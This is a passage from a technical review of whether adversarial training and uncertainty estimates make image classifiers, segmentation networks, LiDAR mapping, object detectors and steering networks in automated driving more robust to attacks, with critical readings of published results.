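| 0.5 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.0 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

The common limit of 8 per pixel value allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.7, well above the value in the last row. On ImageNet, the further training reduced the calibration error by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

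## Does adversarial training make uncertainty estimates more reliable?

Adversarial training limits how far an attacker can raise or lower a network's uncertainty. But it also tends to make the network under-confident on ordinary images, and rescaling the probabilities corrects only part of this. Higher robust accuracy doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty estimates separate mistakes from correct answers any better.

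Lakshminarayanan and colleagues first combined adversarial training with uncertainty estimation in 2016, using it to smooth the predictions of their deep ensembles. On handwritten digits, it improved accuracy and the quality of the predicted probabilities for ensembles of every size, and it worked better than random changes to the training images. On photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as they added networks. They concluded that adversarial training was not strictly necessary in all cases.

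Attacks on the uncertainty estimates themselves came later. Obadinma and colleagues proposed a defence that trains on images from their maximum miscalibration attack. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda and colleagues, *Pattern Recognition*) examines whether standard adversarial training, which is designed only to prevent wrong labels, already gives some protection against these attacks.

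### The uncertainty span

Ledda and colleagues measure the range of entropy that an attacker can reach within the perturbation budget. They call it the uncertainty span:

$$\text{span}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} H\bigl(f(x+\delta)\bigr) \;-\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} H\bigl(f(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for image $x$. An under-confidence attack maximizes the entropy of $f(x)$, and an over-confidence attack minimizes it. If an attacker can move the sign reader's entropy anywhere between 0.09 and 0.78 nats, the span is 0.69 nats. A narrow span also limits attacks with more complicated goals, such as giving every image a random confidence, because they can't move the entropy outside this range.

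Ledda and colleagues estimate the span by running PGD twice on each image. One run pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 100%, and the other pushes all classes towards equal probabilities. PGD can miss the true extremes, so the real span may be wider than the measured one.

The span also depends on the scale of the scores, so a network can have a small span simply because it is never confident. If the linear sign reader has a logit of 2 and absolute weights that add up to 50, a budget of 0.03 lets an attacker move the logit between 0.5 and 3.5, and the confidence between 62% and 97%. This gives a span of 0.53 nats. Dividing every score by 10 narrows the confidence range to 51–59% and the span to 0.015 nats, but the attacker can still reorder the photographs by confidence exactly as before.

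### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

The theoretical part of the study considers two classes, A and B. Suppose that many identical-looking images belong to A with probability $z$ and otherwise to B, and that the network gives A the probability $a$. Ordinary training minimises the average loss

$$-z\ln a-(1-z)\ln(1-a)$$

which is lowest at $a=z$. The ideal network reports the true probability.

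Now suppose that an attacker can lower the probability of the correct class by $b$, whichever class that is. Adversarial training then minimises

$$-z\ln(a-b)-(1-z)\ln(1-a-b)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{z}{a-b}=\frac{1-z}{1-a-b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = z-b(2z-1)$$

If $z$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, the ideal output falls from 0.9 to 0.82, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47 nats. The output falls because one image in ten belongs to B. An output of 0.9 would give B a probability of 0.1, which the attacker could reduce to zero, making the loss on those images infinite. With an output of 0.82, the attacker can only reduce B's probability to 0.08.

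The formula can be rewritten as $a-\tfrac12=(1-2b)(z-\tfrac12)$. The attack shrinks the distance from 50% by the same proportion for every image, here a fifth. As long as $b$ is below one half, the predicted class stays the same and the entropy never falls.

Ledda and colleagues infer that adversarial training gives some protection against both under-confidence and over-confidence attacks. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, and adversarial training keeps more images from reaching it, which limits under-confidence attacks. Over-confidence attacks start from a higher entropy, so they have to lower it by more before the network is confident.

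### Gaps in the argument

The proof assumes unlimited data, which removes all epistemic uncertainty, so it doesn't cover an unfamiliar type of sign. It also assumes that training reaches a perfect balance between the network and the attacker. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the theory as a guide for research.

Another weakness is that the proof treats $b$ as fixed, although $b$ is the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and the attacked image, which changes during training. If training reduced $b$ to zero, the loss of confidence would vanish too. Fixing $b$ also leads to an odd result for clear images. If every image belongs to A, the term for B disappears and the ideal output is 1, but if one image in a million belongs to B, the ideal output drops to about 0.9.

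With more than two classes, robust labels don't prevent under-confidence attacks. Suppose a network gives one class 28% and each of nine others 8%. The entropy is 2.17 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes, but the predicted class still leads each of the others by 20 percentage points. An attacker can therefore raise the entropy to this level without changing the predicted label.

The inference about over-confidence attacks is informal. A higher starting entropy helps only if the attacker can't also move the entropy further than before, and the theorem doesn't limit how far the entropy can move.

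### Tests on 23 robust classifiers

Ledda and colleagues tested 15 CIFAR-10 and 8 ImageNet networks from the public collection RobustBench, all trained to resist attacks. They attacked 8,000 test images from each dataset with 150 PGD steps. The perturbation budget was 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

They also measured calibration with a signed error, which is positive when accuracy exceeds confidence. The table shows six of the networks with the study's own labels. The largest possible entropy is 2.30 nats on CIFAR-10 and 6.91 on ImageNet.

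| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean span (nats) | Signed error, clean | After over-confidence attack | After under-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2, ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| C11, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| C1, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| C14, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
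| I8, ConvNeXt-L (ImageNet) | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| I1, ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

On clean images, 21 of the 23 networks were under-confident, as the theorem predicts. Even after the over-confidence attack, only nine were over-confident on average. However, a network that is under-confident on average can still make individual mistakes with high confidence, and those mistakes matter most in automated driving.

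The averages also don't show how much the results differed between images. For C1 and three similar networks, the under-confidence attack left many images at an entropy of about 0.1 nats but raised many others to around 1.6.

C10, a network based on differential equations, had the smallest span, 0.149. Ledda and colleagues mark this result as unreliable because such networks often give the attacker uninformative gradients. Even AutoAttack overestimates C10's robustness, and the best available figure for its robust accuracy comes from a transfer attack.

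Ledda and colleagues see a slight link, with some exceptions, between higher robust accuracy and a smaller span. Span is much more strongly linked to under-confidence. For the 14 CIFAR-10 networks other than C10, the rank correlation calculated from their figures is about −0.44 between span and robust accuracy and about −0.84 between span and under-confidence on clean images. C2, the clearest case, has the smallest reliable span and one of the lowest robust accuracies, and its confidence on clean images is far below its accuracy. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore be the effect of scale shown in the linear example.

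All 23 classifiers were trained for robustness, so this experiment included no ordinary network for comparison. The evidence that ordinary classifiers are more vulnerable comes mainly from earlier attacks on them.

### Unfamiliar images and segmentation

Ledda and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could stop six of the CIFAR-10 networks from detecting unfamiliar images. They mixed 8,000 ordinary test images with 800 from ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had not learned, and attacked only the unfamiliar images to lower their predictive entropy. For five networks, the detection AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 at a budget of 8. For C14, which had the widest span, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so predictions were usually more certain for the attacked unfamiliar images than for the familiar ones.

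When the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, the attack lowered the AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.09. But five of the six networks detected the digits poorly even without an attack, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.78. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, found more generally that networks trained against changes limited per pixel were worse than ordinary ones at detecting unfamiliar images. Adversarial training may thus protect an uncertainty estimate that is less useful even without an attack.

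The journal version adds a comparison between a robust network and an undefended one in semantic segmentation. Ledda and colleagues attacked both on photographs with 21 possible classes per pixel, using 100 PGD steps and a budget of 8, and averaged the entropy over all the pixels of each image. The mean span was 2.64 nats for the undefended network, out of a possible 3.04, and 0.25 for the robust one. For nearly every image, the attacker could lower the undefended network's uncertainty to almost zero or raise it above 2.5 nats.

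This is the study's most direct evidence that adversarial training helps, but the two networks also have different designs, so the training may not explain the whole difference. The test also showed that pushing every pixel towards one class, an attack meant to lower uncertainty, can raise it in a robust network if the labels don't change. Ledda and colleagues therefore combined this attack with one that strengthens each pixel's current label.

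### The cost on ordinary images

Under-confidence makes a sign reader less useful when nobody is attacking it. If the reader accepts only answers with at least 90% confidence, it will hand a sign over to the driver when its confidence is 82%, even if it reads about 90% of such signs correctly.

Croce and colleagues measured calibration on CIFAR-10. Networks trained against attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount had an average calibration error of 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. One of these robust networks had an error of 70%. Almost all the robust networks were under-confident. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the gap in calibration error between robust and ordinary networks but didn't eliminate it.

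The two-class formula suggests one reason why a single temperature may not be enough. With $b=0.1$, when the true probability is 90%, a temperature of 0.69 corrects the network's output from 82% to 90%. When the true probability is 99%, the same temperature raises the output only from 89.2% to 95.5%. When it is 60%, the output rises from 58% to 61.5%, which is slightly too high.

Recalibration also removes some of the protection against over-confidence attacks. Suppose an attacker can raise the 82% confidence to 92%. After rescaling with a temperature of 0.69, the same change to the image raises it to 97%. Rescaling doesn't change how images rank by confidence in this two-class case, so a system that always rejects the least confident tenth would behave as before. But a system that accepts predictions above a fixed threshold of 95% would now accept the attacked image.

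*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that adversarial training substantially improved calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, both before and after temperature scaling. Networks trained against changes of limited Euclidean length had an average calibration error of 10.5% before scaling and 5.8% after. For networks trained with a per-pixel limit, the errors were 10.8% and 6.7%. These results are compatible with those on clean images, because an ordinary network often stays confident when blur or noise makes it less accurate, so a less confident network can be better calibrated on corrupted images.

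Rescaling is also a useful check on claims of robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) examined text classifiers, some of them adversarially trained. Calibrating the temperature significantly reduced the apparent robustness of several over-confident classifiers, because part of it had come from extreme scores that hindered the attack. Ordinary calibration did not reveal the problem in a deliberately under-confident classifier, which required a separate search for a suitable temperature.

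Another option is to build calibration into the training. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, do this for networks with a Lipschitz bound $L$, which get their robustness from the bound instead of from training on attacked images. If the correct class leads by $m$, no change with a Euclidean length below

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter the label. Temperature scaling divides both $m$ and $L$ by $T$, so it can repair the calibration but leaves the guaranteed radius unchanged. A very low bound makes under-confidence unavoidable, because the network can't move from one confident answer to another over a short distance.

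LiST adjusts the bound during training. After each pass through the training data, it finds the best temperature $T$ on held-out images and replaces $L$ with $L/T$. If $T$ is 0.8, the network is under-confident and its bound rises by 25%. The process settles at $T=1$, where the network needs no rescaling. Calculating the right bound in advance doesn't work, because the bound also affects what the network learns. In one experiment, a network with $L=1$ needed its scores multiplied by about 1.85, but the bound that gave a calibrated network was about 32.

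Once the bound has settled, Chiron and colleagues fix it and train on the held-out images as well. Raising the bound generally improves accuracy but reduces robustness, so calibration involves a trade-off here too. A separate setting in the loss lets the designer choose a different balance between the two while keeping the network calibrated.

### Whether the mistakes come last

Selective prediction depends more on how the answers rank by confidence than on average confidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) reports that the confidence of robust models can help to reject wrong answers on clean and even attacked images. It also reports that these models seem to overfit to the attacks used in training.

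In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac and colleagues (July 2026) compared several kinds of adversarial training under the same conditions. They also proposed a new one, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT). It trains an evidential network with one Dirichlet number $\alpha_k$ per class, and the entropy of the resulting class probabilities serves as the uncertainty. For each training image, PGD looks for the change that most distorts the logarithms of these numbers. The network then learns to classify the clean image correctly and to keep the two sets of logarithms close together:

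$$L = L_{\text{evidential}} + \lambda\,D(\ln\alpha_{\text{clean}},\,\ln\alpha_{\text{attacked}})$$

$D$ measures the difference between the two sets, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The retraining of CLIP described earlier also matched Dirichlet distributions, but not their logarithms. Using the logarithms has the advantage that limiting their change also limits the change in the probabilities. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, no class probability can change by more than a factor of about 1.22.

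Sournac and colleagues score selective prediction with the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). This is the share of all inputs that the model both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all coverage levels, and lower is better. For an error rate $e$, it equals

$$\frac{e^2}{2} + e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

where the AUROC is for separating wrong answers from correct ones. A method can therefore improve its score by making fewer mistakes or by ordering them better. The last column of the table uses this formula to work out the AUROC from the published figures. The results are for CIFAR-10 with basic image augmentation and a budget of 8 for AutoAttack. TRADES and IKL-AT are two established methods that train the network to give similar predictions for clean and attacked images.

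| Training | Accuracy, clean / AutoAttack | AUGRC, clean / AutoAttack | Implied AUROC, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% / 51.6% | 2.79% / 12.32% | 0.87 / 0.98 |
| TRADES | 84.5% / 52.9% | 3.83% / 12.82% | 0.80 / 0.93 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% / 56.2% | 3.48% / 11.27% | 0.81 / 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% / 55.4% | 2.20% / 10.70% | 0.86 / 0.97 |

IKL-AT had the highest accuracy under attack, but its uncertainty estimates separated mistakes from correct predictions less well than those of standard adversarial training. This supports the study's finding that higher accuracy under attack doesn't reliably bring better uncertainty estimates. EV-AT avoided most of this loss in separation. It separated mistakes from correct predictions about as well as standard adversarial training, so its advantage over that method came from making fewer mistakes.

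Averaged across four kinds of image augmentation, with clean and attacked images counted equally, EV-AT reached an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUGRC of 6.52%, compared with 68.1% and 7.85% for standard adversarial training. EV-AT also beat IKL-AT when the attack's change to the image was limited in Euclidean length, with an accuracy of 83.0% compared with 81.4% and an AUGRC of 2.49% compared with 3.56%.

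A method with a high AUROC can still make confident mistakes. Sournac and colleagues calculated how many attacked images three established methods could answer with at most 5% of the accepted answers wrong. With one type of augmentation, the methods could answer only 18% to 26% of the images, while a perfect ordering by uncertainty would have allowed more than half. AutoAttack tries only to change the label, so these scores don't measure robustness to an attacker who also lowers the entropy of the wrong answers, which could make them harder to reject.

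Tests of EV-AT's components show that its results depend not only on the Dirichlet distribution but also on training against small harmful changes to the network's weights. Without this training step, its AUGRC with the same augmentation rose from 6.67% to 8.21%, worse than the 7.93% of standard adversarial training. The special attack on the Dirichlet numbers was not essential, since replacing it with an ordinary attack on the label during training gave a slightly better AUGRC of 6.38% and almost the same accuracy.

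## What happens to uncertainty when driving perception is attacked?

Attacks on networks that label road scenes often change the networks' uncertainty enough for a simple method to detect them, even when the attack only removes pedestrians from the network's output. However, the attacks in the main tests were not designed to evade detection, and one strong attack that leaves the network confident was hard to detect. Adding an uncertainty estimate to an object detector has also raised its accuracy under attack, but the experiments don't make clear why.

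### Uncertainty about a whole scene

The sign classifier gives one answer for one small image, but a car also has to find the road, vehicles and people in the full camera image. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, so it produces an uncertainty value for each one. At 512 by 1,024 pixels, that is 524,288 values, and averaging them can hide a change in the ones that matter most. If an attack raises the entropy from 0.2 to 1.5 nats on a pedestrian covering 4,000 pixels and leaves the other pixels unchanged, the average over the image rises by only about 0.01 nats.

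Object detection instead draws a box around each object and names its class, so both the class and the position of each box can be uncertain. Catak, Yue and Ali (2021), in *Prediction Surface Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured positional uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. They ran each image through a detector 20 times and grouped boxes whose centres lay close together, assuming that these showed the same object. For each group, they measured the area over which each corner of the box was scattered, then averaged these areas over the corners and over all the objects in the image.

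Catak and colleagues tested three detectors (YOLO, SSD300 and SSD512) on four datasets of road and car photographs. Detection was less accurate on images where the corners of the predicted boxes were more scattered. They did not attack any images, so they studied ordinary mistakes and tested none of the four relations between uncertainty and attacks.

An attacker could also exploit the method's requirement of at least three boxes per group. If a patch hides a pedestrian from the detector in all 20 passes, the method has no boxes from which to estimate uncertainty. A segmentation network still gives probabilities for the pixels where the pedestrian stands.

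### Detecting attacks from the uncertainty map

*Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) introduced a detector that uses only the segmentation network's normal output from one pass. For each pixel, it computes the entropy, the margin and the total probability of all classes except the predicted one. It averages each measure over the image and also records the average probability of each class. With the 19 classes commonly used for Cityscapes, a collection of German street photographs, this gives 22 numbers per image.

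They compared several ways to classify an image from these numbers. The simplest puts a threshold on the average entropy. Two others are trained on clean images and flag outliers. They trained a fourth, logistic regression, on clean images and on images altered by one weak attack with a budget of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, then tested it on other attacks. A larger follow-up, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024), added a small neural network that takes the whole entropy map as input instead of the averages.

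The first study used Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. It ran most attacks on the segmentation networks DeepLabv3+ and HRNet, and tested printed-style patches on BiSeNet and DDRNet. The follow-up used only Cityscapes, with three convolutional networks (PIDNet, DDRNet and DeepLabv3+) and two transformers (SETR and SegFormer). The attacks included FGSM and its iterative version, at budgets of 4, 8 and 16, and attacks designed for segmentation. Some of the segmentation attacks try to make the network output the label map of an unrelated street scene, while others try to delete one class and leave the other labels unchanged.

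The table summarises the follow-up's results for DeepLabv3+:

| Attack | Effect on the output | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, any wrong label | more wrong pixels at larger budgets | better at larger budgets |
| Iterative FGSM, any wrong label | a few classes cover large areas, often with low uncertainty | poor, although the attack is strong |
| FGSM towards the least likely class | larger changes in uncertainty | better than for FGSM without a target |
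| ALMA prox or DAG towards another scene | the other scene appears, with high uncertainty in some areas | good |
| PGD or SSMM towards another scene | large areas of the other scene appear with little uncertainty | worse than for ALMA prox and DAG |
| Removal of pedestrians or cars | few pixels change | AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00 |

The poor result for iterative FGSM fits the pattern in image classification, where an attack that continues after the label has changed often makes the network more certain. Maag and Fischer noticed that under this attack entropy was low except along the edges of the predicted regions, so average uncertainty fell below its normal level. A detector therefore has to look for unusually low entropy as well as unusually high entropy.

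The detection of removed pedestrians is the most relevant result for driving. In the first study, logistic regression correctly classified up to 96.89% of images as clean or attacked, even though only around 15% of the pixels in the attacked images had wrong labels. But the attack used a budget of 25.5, about three times the common budget of 8. Noise that strong may disturb the uncertainty in other parts of the image, so a weaker attack that still removed the pedestrian might be harder to detect.

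Detection also depended on the network. It was generally better on PIDNet, which was easier to attack than DeepLabv3+, and worse on the two transformers, which were often more robust. Missed attacks matter less if they did little harm, but the iterative FGSM result shows that a damaging attack can be missed too. Logistic regression was clearly the best classifier on the transformers, but the methods trained only on clean images did better on DDRNet.

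In the follow-up, detection accuracy averaged 89.36% across attacks and networks. Maag and colleagues tried 40 thresholds and used the accuracy at the best one, but a car would need a threshold fixed before anyone knew which attack to expect. At this accuracy, the detector would also wrongly flag about 11% of clean images, or roughly 190 a minute at 30 images per second, if half the test images were attacked and the errors were split evenly between attacked and clean images.

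The attackers in both studies had full access to the segmentation network but did not know about the detector, which both studies assume stays private. Ledda and colleagues' attacks on the average entropy of an undefended segmentation network suggest that this assumption matters. Keeping all 22 numbers normal while deleting a pedestrian would be harder than controlling the entropy alone, but nobody in these studies tried it.

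The two studies therefore test whether uncertainty differs between attacked and clean images, but not whether the detector still works against an adaptive attack or whether street scenes that already have high uncertainty are easier to attack.

*Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) uses uncertainty to strengthen an attack. The attack gives more weight to pixels whose labels are easy to change and ignores those that already have a confident wrong label. The weighting is based on the idea that uncertain predictions are easier to attack, applied here to pixels within a single image. A stronger attack only partly supports this idea, because ignoring pixels that are already wrong could help by itself.

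### False laser points

Many automated vehicles also use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. An attacker can add false points by sending pulses back to the sensor. Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation*, studied how such attacks affect a map of the areas the sensor can see. This kind of map helps distinguish an object that is suspiciously missing from one that is hidden behind a parked car.

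Adding only 100 to 150 false points reduced the precision of conventional geometric mapping methods by 18% to 60%. The researchers instead trained a segmentation network to produce the map, and used the spread between dropout passes as the uncertainty of each cell. When they trained the network only on clean data, false points degraded the map but also markedly raised the uncertainty. When the training data included such attacks, the network's maps were nearly as good under attack as without one.

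Hallyburton and colleagues propose flagging cells with unusually high uncertainty. They illustrate this with example maps and give no detection rate. They argue that an attacker could adapt to simple filters for false points, but they did not test one who adapts to the uncertainty threshold. Like the segmentation studies, their study tests whether uncertainty rises under attack.

In a limited test, their results also show that dropout passes gave a measure of uncertainty but did not consistently make the network harder to fool. Among networks trained on attacks, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90 with dropout passes and 0.93 without them on simulated streets, and 0.82 with them and 0.84 without them on real driving data. Dropout did better only on data from a small indoor robot, where the score was 0.86 compared with 0.82.

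### Using disagreement to recover a stop sign

A system can also use uncertainty to repair an attacked prediction instead of raising an alarm. *AdROD*, the ensemble defence for camera-based object detection, generates ten detectors from random noise for each image. Each detector gives every candidate location an objectness score, which estimates whether an object is there. A patch on a stop sign may suppress this score in some detectors but not others, while ordinary false detections tend to appear more consistently across detectors.

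The system therefore ranks the locations by how much the ten scores vary. It keeps all detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, and keeps weaker ones only if they are at one of the ten locations where the scores vary most. It then merges the result with the original detector's output.

In the published tests, the ensemble's diversity provided the protection, and the uncertainty ranking helped to make the defence usable on ordinary images. A published patch attack on stop signs succeeded in 72.8% of images without a defence, and in 19.5% when the system kept every detection from any of the ten detectors. But this rule also kept many false detections, and average precision on clean images fell from 0.562 to 0.424. Ranking by disagreement and merging with the original detector raised it to 0.541 without losing the robustness.

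The method would fail if a patch suppressed the sign in all ten detectors, because they would not disagree. It draws fresh noise for each image, so an attacker cannot predict the exact detectors, but Carlini and Wagner overcame the randomness of dropout by attacking many sampled networks together. Running all ten detectors takes about 13 times as long as running one, which reduced the speed on a small onboard computer to 5.4 images per second. A faster mode starts the ensemble only when a tracked object suddenly disappears, so uncertainty does not trigger it.

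### Object detection shared between vehicles

Vehicles can extend their view by sharing LiDAR data, but a compromised vehicle can send altered data to the others. *Uncertainty Quantification for Collaborative Object Detection Under Adversarial Attacks* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TUQCP, a framework that combines adversarial training, a learned variance and conformal calibration to make shared detection more robust.

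During training, PGD alters the data from randomly chosen vehicles to increase classification errors. The detector trains on the altered data, and an additional output estimates the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each box coordinate. The loss for this output has the same form as the loss for a steering angle with a learned variance. The detector and this output train together, so the uncertainty loss can also change the predicted boxes.

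Conformal calibration then corrects the width of the uncertainty intervals. For each coordinate in a validation set, it divides the absolute error by $\sigma$, and it finds the value $q$ that about 90% of the results do not exceed. The interval for a new prediction $\hat y$ is

$$[\hat y-q\sigma,\ \hat y+q\sigma]$$

If the network places the edge of a car at 12 metres, with $\sigma=0.2$ and $q=2$, the interval runs from 11.6 to 12.4 metres.

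Huang and colleagues tested TUQCP on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset in which two to five vehicles share data at intersections. In the main tests, two sources sent altered data, and the PGD attack took 25 steps with a budget of 0.5. An earlier study on the same dataset, *Uncertainty Quantification of Collaborative Detection for Self-Driving* (2022), found that its uncertainty method improved average precision by up to 3.04% when there was no attack.

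The reported 80.41% gain is a relative improvement, not an accuracy. It matches the average gain across five detectors that share data, measured by both a looser and a stricter standard for correct boxes. For V2VNet, one of the five, average precision under attack rose from 28.2 to 51.7 out of 100 by the looser standard. A sixth detector, which used data from only one vehicle, improved by 40% to 47%.

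Tests with another of the detectors, DiscoNet, show what happened as the researchers added parts of the framework. The table gives average precision by the looser standard:

| Version of DiscoNet | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.8 | 25.3 |
| Learned uncertainty | 68.8 | 40.9 |
| Learned uncertainty and adversarial training | – | 45.1 |
| Full TUQCP, with conformal calibration | 54.5 | 47.7 |

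Under attack, the full framework gained 22.5 points. Of these, 15.7 (about 70%) came when the researchers added learned uncertainty, 4.2 when they added adversarial training and 2.6 when they added conformal calibration. This split depends on the order in which they added the parts. They did not test adversarial training without learned uncertainty, and adversarial training alone might have produced much of the 15.7-point gain. The table therefore does not show how much of the 80.41% comes from uncertainty.

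It is also unclear why learned uncertainty should help so much against attacks the network did not see in training. The extra loss may have made the features more stable, or it may have made the gradients less useful to PGD, as happened with the Bayesian networks that seemed robust until Feng and colleagues corrected the attack. Testing the new version on perturbations computed against the original DiscoNet would help distinguish these explanations. The gain from conformal calibration is also puzzling, because multiplying the interval widths by $q$ does not move the boxes. Calibration could improve detection only by influencing training, and the difference of 2.6 points might instead be variation between training runs.

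On unaltered data, the full framework lost 16 points, while the version with only learned uncertainty lost 2. Based on these averages, the full framework would perform better overall if more than about two-thirds of the scenes were attacked.

Tests with different budgets suggest that adversarial training caused much of the loss in accuracy. With training and test attacks at a budget of 0.9, average precision was 17.7. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the attack, but the same network also scored 17.7 without an attack. At a budget of 0.1, average precision was 41.4 both with and without an attack. A small gap between attacked and unattacked accuracy is therefore a poor sign of robustness here.

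TUQCP mainly tests whether an uncertainty-aware model is harder to fool. The attacks used full access to the model and targeted its predicted classes and boxes. None was designed to narrow the uncertainty intervals around a wrong position or widen those around a correct one. The paper also does not report how often the intervals contained the true position. As the paper describes the algorithm, PGD alters the training scenes but not the validation scenes used for calibration, so the 90% guarantee would not extend to attacked data.

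### Retraining on uncertain inputs

Unal, Catak and colleagues (2022), in *Towards robust autonomous driving systems through adversarial test set generation*, used uncertainty to choose new training data. Their networks classified LiDAR points from objects that had already been cut out of the scene, such as cars, bicycles and pedestrians. For each object, they searched for noise that minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{U}+\|\text{noise}\|+\beta\,\mathbf{1}(y=\hat y)$$

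where $U$ is the variance between dropout passes. The first term favours high uncertainty, the second keeps the noise small, and the third adds a penalty while the predicted class $\hat y$ is still the correct class $y$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The search used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, so it did not need gradients. The researchers then added the noisy objects to the training set with their correct labels and retrained the network.

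A small network's accuracy rose from 62% to 73%, a gain reported as 12 percentage points, and its average uncertainty fell. The accuracy of PointNet, a network designed for point clouds, rose from about 85% to 96%.

The first gain comes from the best of 16 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Four combinations lowered accuracy, one of them by 9.4 points, and the average gain over all 16 was only 4.1 points. If the researchers chose the best combination by its score on the test data, the reported gain is too high. They also balanced the classes by oversampling rare objects before splitting the data into training and test sets. If the oversampling duplicated objects, the same object could appear in both sets, which would make both the original and the retrained network look better than they were.

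It is unclear whether choosing the noise by uncertainty caused the improvement. Unal and colleagues compared the retrained network with the original, but not with one retrained on the same amount of random noise or on ordinary adversarial examples. Either might have helped as much, particularly since the original network was not very accurate.

Their search resembles an under-confidence attack, except that it also rewards a wrong label. The researchers retrained the network on the resulting inputs and tested whether this made it more robust, so the study is most relevant to the claim that uncertainty-aware models are harder to fool. But they did not report accuracy under FGSM or PGD, and a higher score after retraining does not show how the network would respond to those attacks. They also did not test whether the uncertainty could reveal an attack, or whether objects with high uncertainty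 before any change were easier to attack.

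## Does uncertainty help when steering or lane keeping is attacked?

Using uncertainty has helped keep a simulated car in its lane during an attack, but the attacker did not try to control the uncertainty. A lane-centring system modified to use uncertainty drifted 0.1 to 0.4 metres on roads with an adversarial patch, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 metres for the original system. Other studies use uncertainty to predict when a simulated car will leave the road, but the failures they examine come mostly from bad weather and faulty networks.

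### What changes when the output moves the car

A steering network outputs an angle, so an attacker has no label to change or decision boundary to cross. An attack can also change the angle without changing the uncertainty. In the earlier steering example, four networks gave angles of 2°, 3°, 3° and 4°, with a model variance of 0.5. If an attack adds 5° to all four, the car turns much more sharply, but the model variance is still 0.5.

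A small steering error can carry a car out of its lane if it lasts. If a car with 2.7 metres between its axles travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with its front wheels pointing 0.1° too far to the left, it drifts 0.13 metres in one second and 0.52 metres in two. After about 2.4 seconds, the drift reaches 0.74 metres, which is enough to cross the line of a motorway lane. An error of the same average size that alternated between left and right several times a second would leave the car close to its path. The car can also recover from a drift, because the camera soon shows that it is off-centre and a working network steers it back.

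A test on stored images can't show whether steering errors grow or the vehicle recovers. For this reason, *AD$^2$* (2026), which evaluates attacks on complete driving systems, criticises an earlier steering study. That study counted an attack as successful if the steering angle changed by more than a threshold, without checking whether the change would lead to a traffic violation. A closed-loop test can check this because the model's outputs move the vehicle and so determine its next camera images.

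A moving car always needs a steering angle, so a steering model can't simply withhold an uncertain prediction as a traffic-sign classifier can. Uncertainty estimates therefore protect the car only if the system responds to them, for example by slowing down, following an earlier path or alerting the driver.

### Passing sensor noise through a steering network

Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, estimated the uncertainty of a steering network without retraining it. Their method treats each pixel as a normal distribution centred on the recorded value, with a variance matching the camera's known noise. Each layer computes the mean and variance of its outputs from those of its inputs, and the last layer gives a steering angle and a data variance.

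The method repeats this calculation in 20 Monte Carlo dropout passes and adds the data and model variances. Because every pass includes the sensor noise, more noise can raise the model variance too. For a network trained without dropout, the researchers try 20 dropout rates and keep the rate that best fits labelled data.

They tested the method on about 70,000 road images from Udacity, an online education company. The images came from six recording settings, five for training and one for testing. The table compares the method with three others on the same type of network. The last column shows how well the predicted angles and variances together fit the human driver's steering, and lower is better:

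| Method | Retraining needed | Typical steering error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout only | yes | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| Sensor noise only | yes | 0.10 | −0.89 |
| Dropout and learned variance | yes | 0.11 | −1.1 |
| Dropout and sensor noise | no | 0.09 | −1.0 |

The combined method matched dropout's steering accuracy, and its uncertainty estimates were nearly as good as the best. It produced about ten estimates per second, so a car at 20 metres per second would travel 2 metres between estimates.

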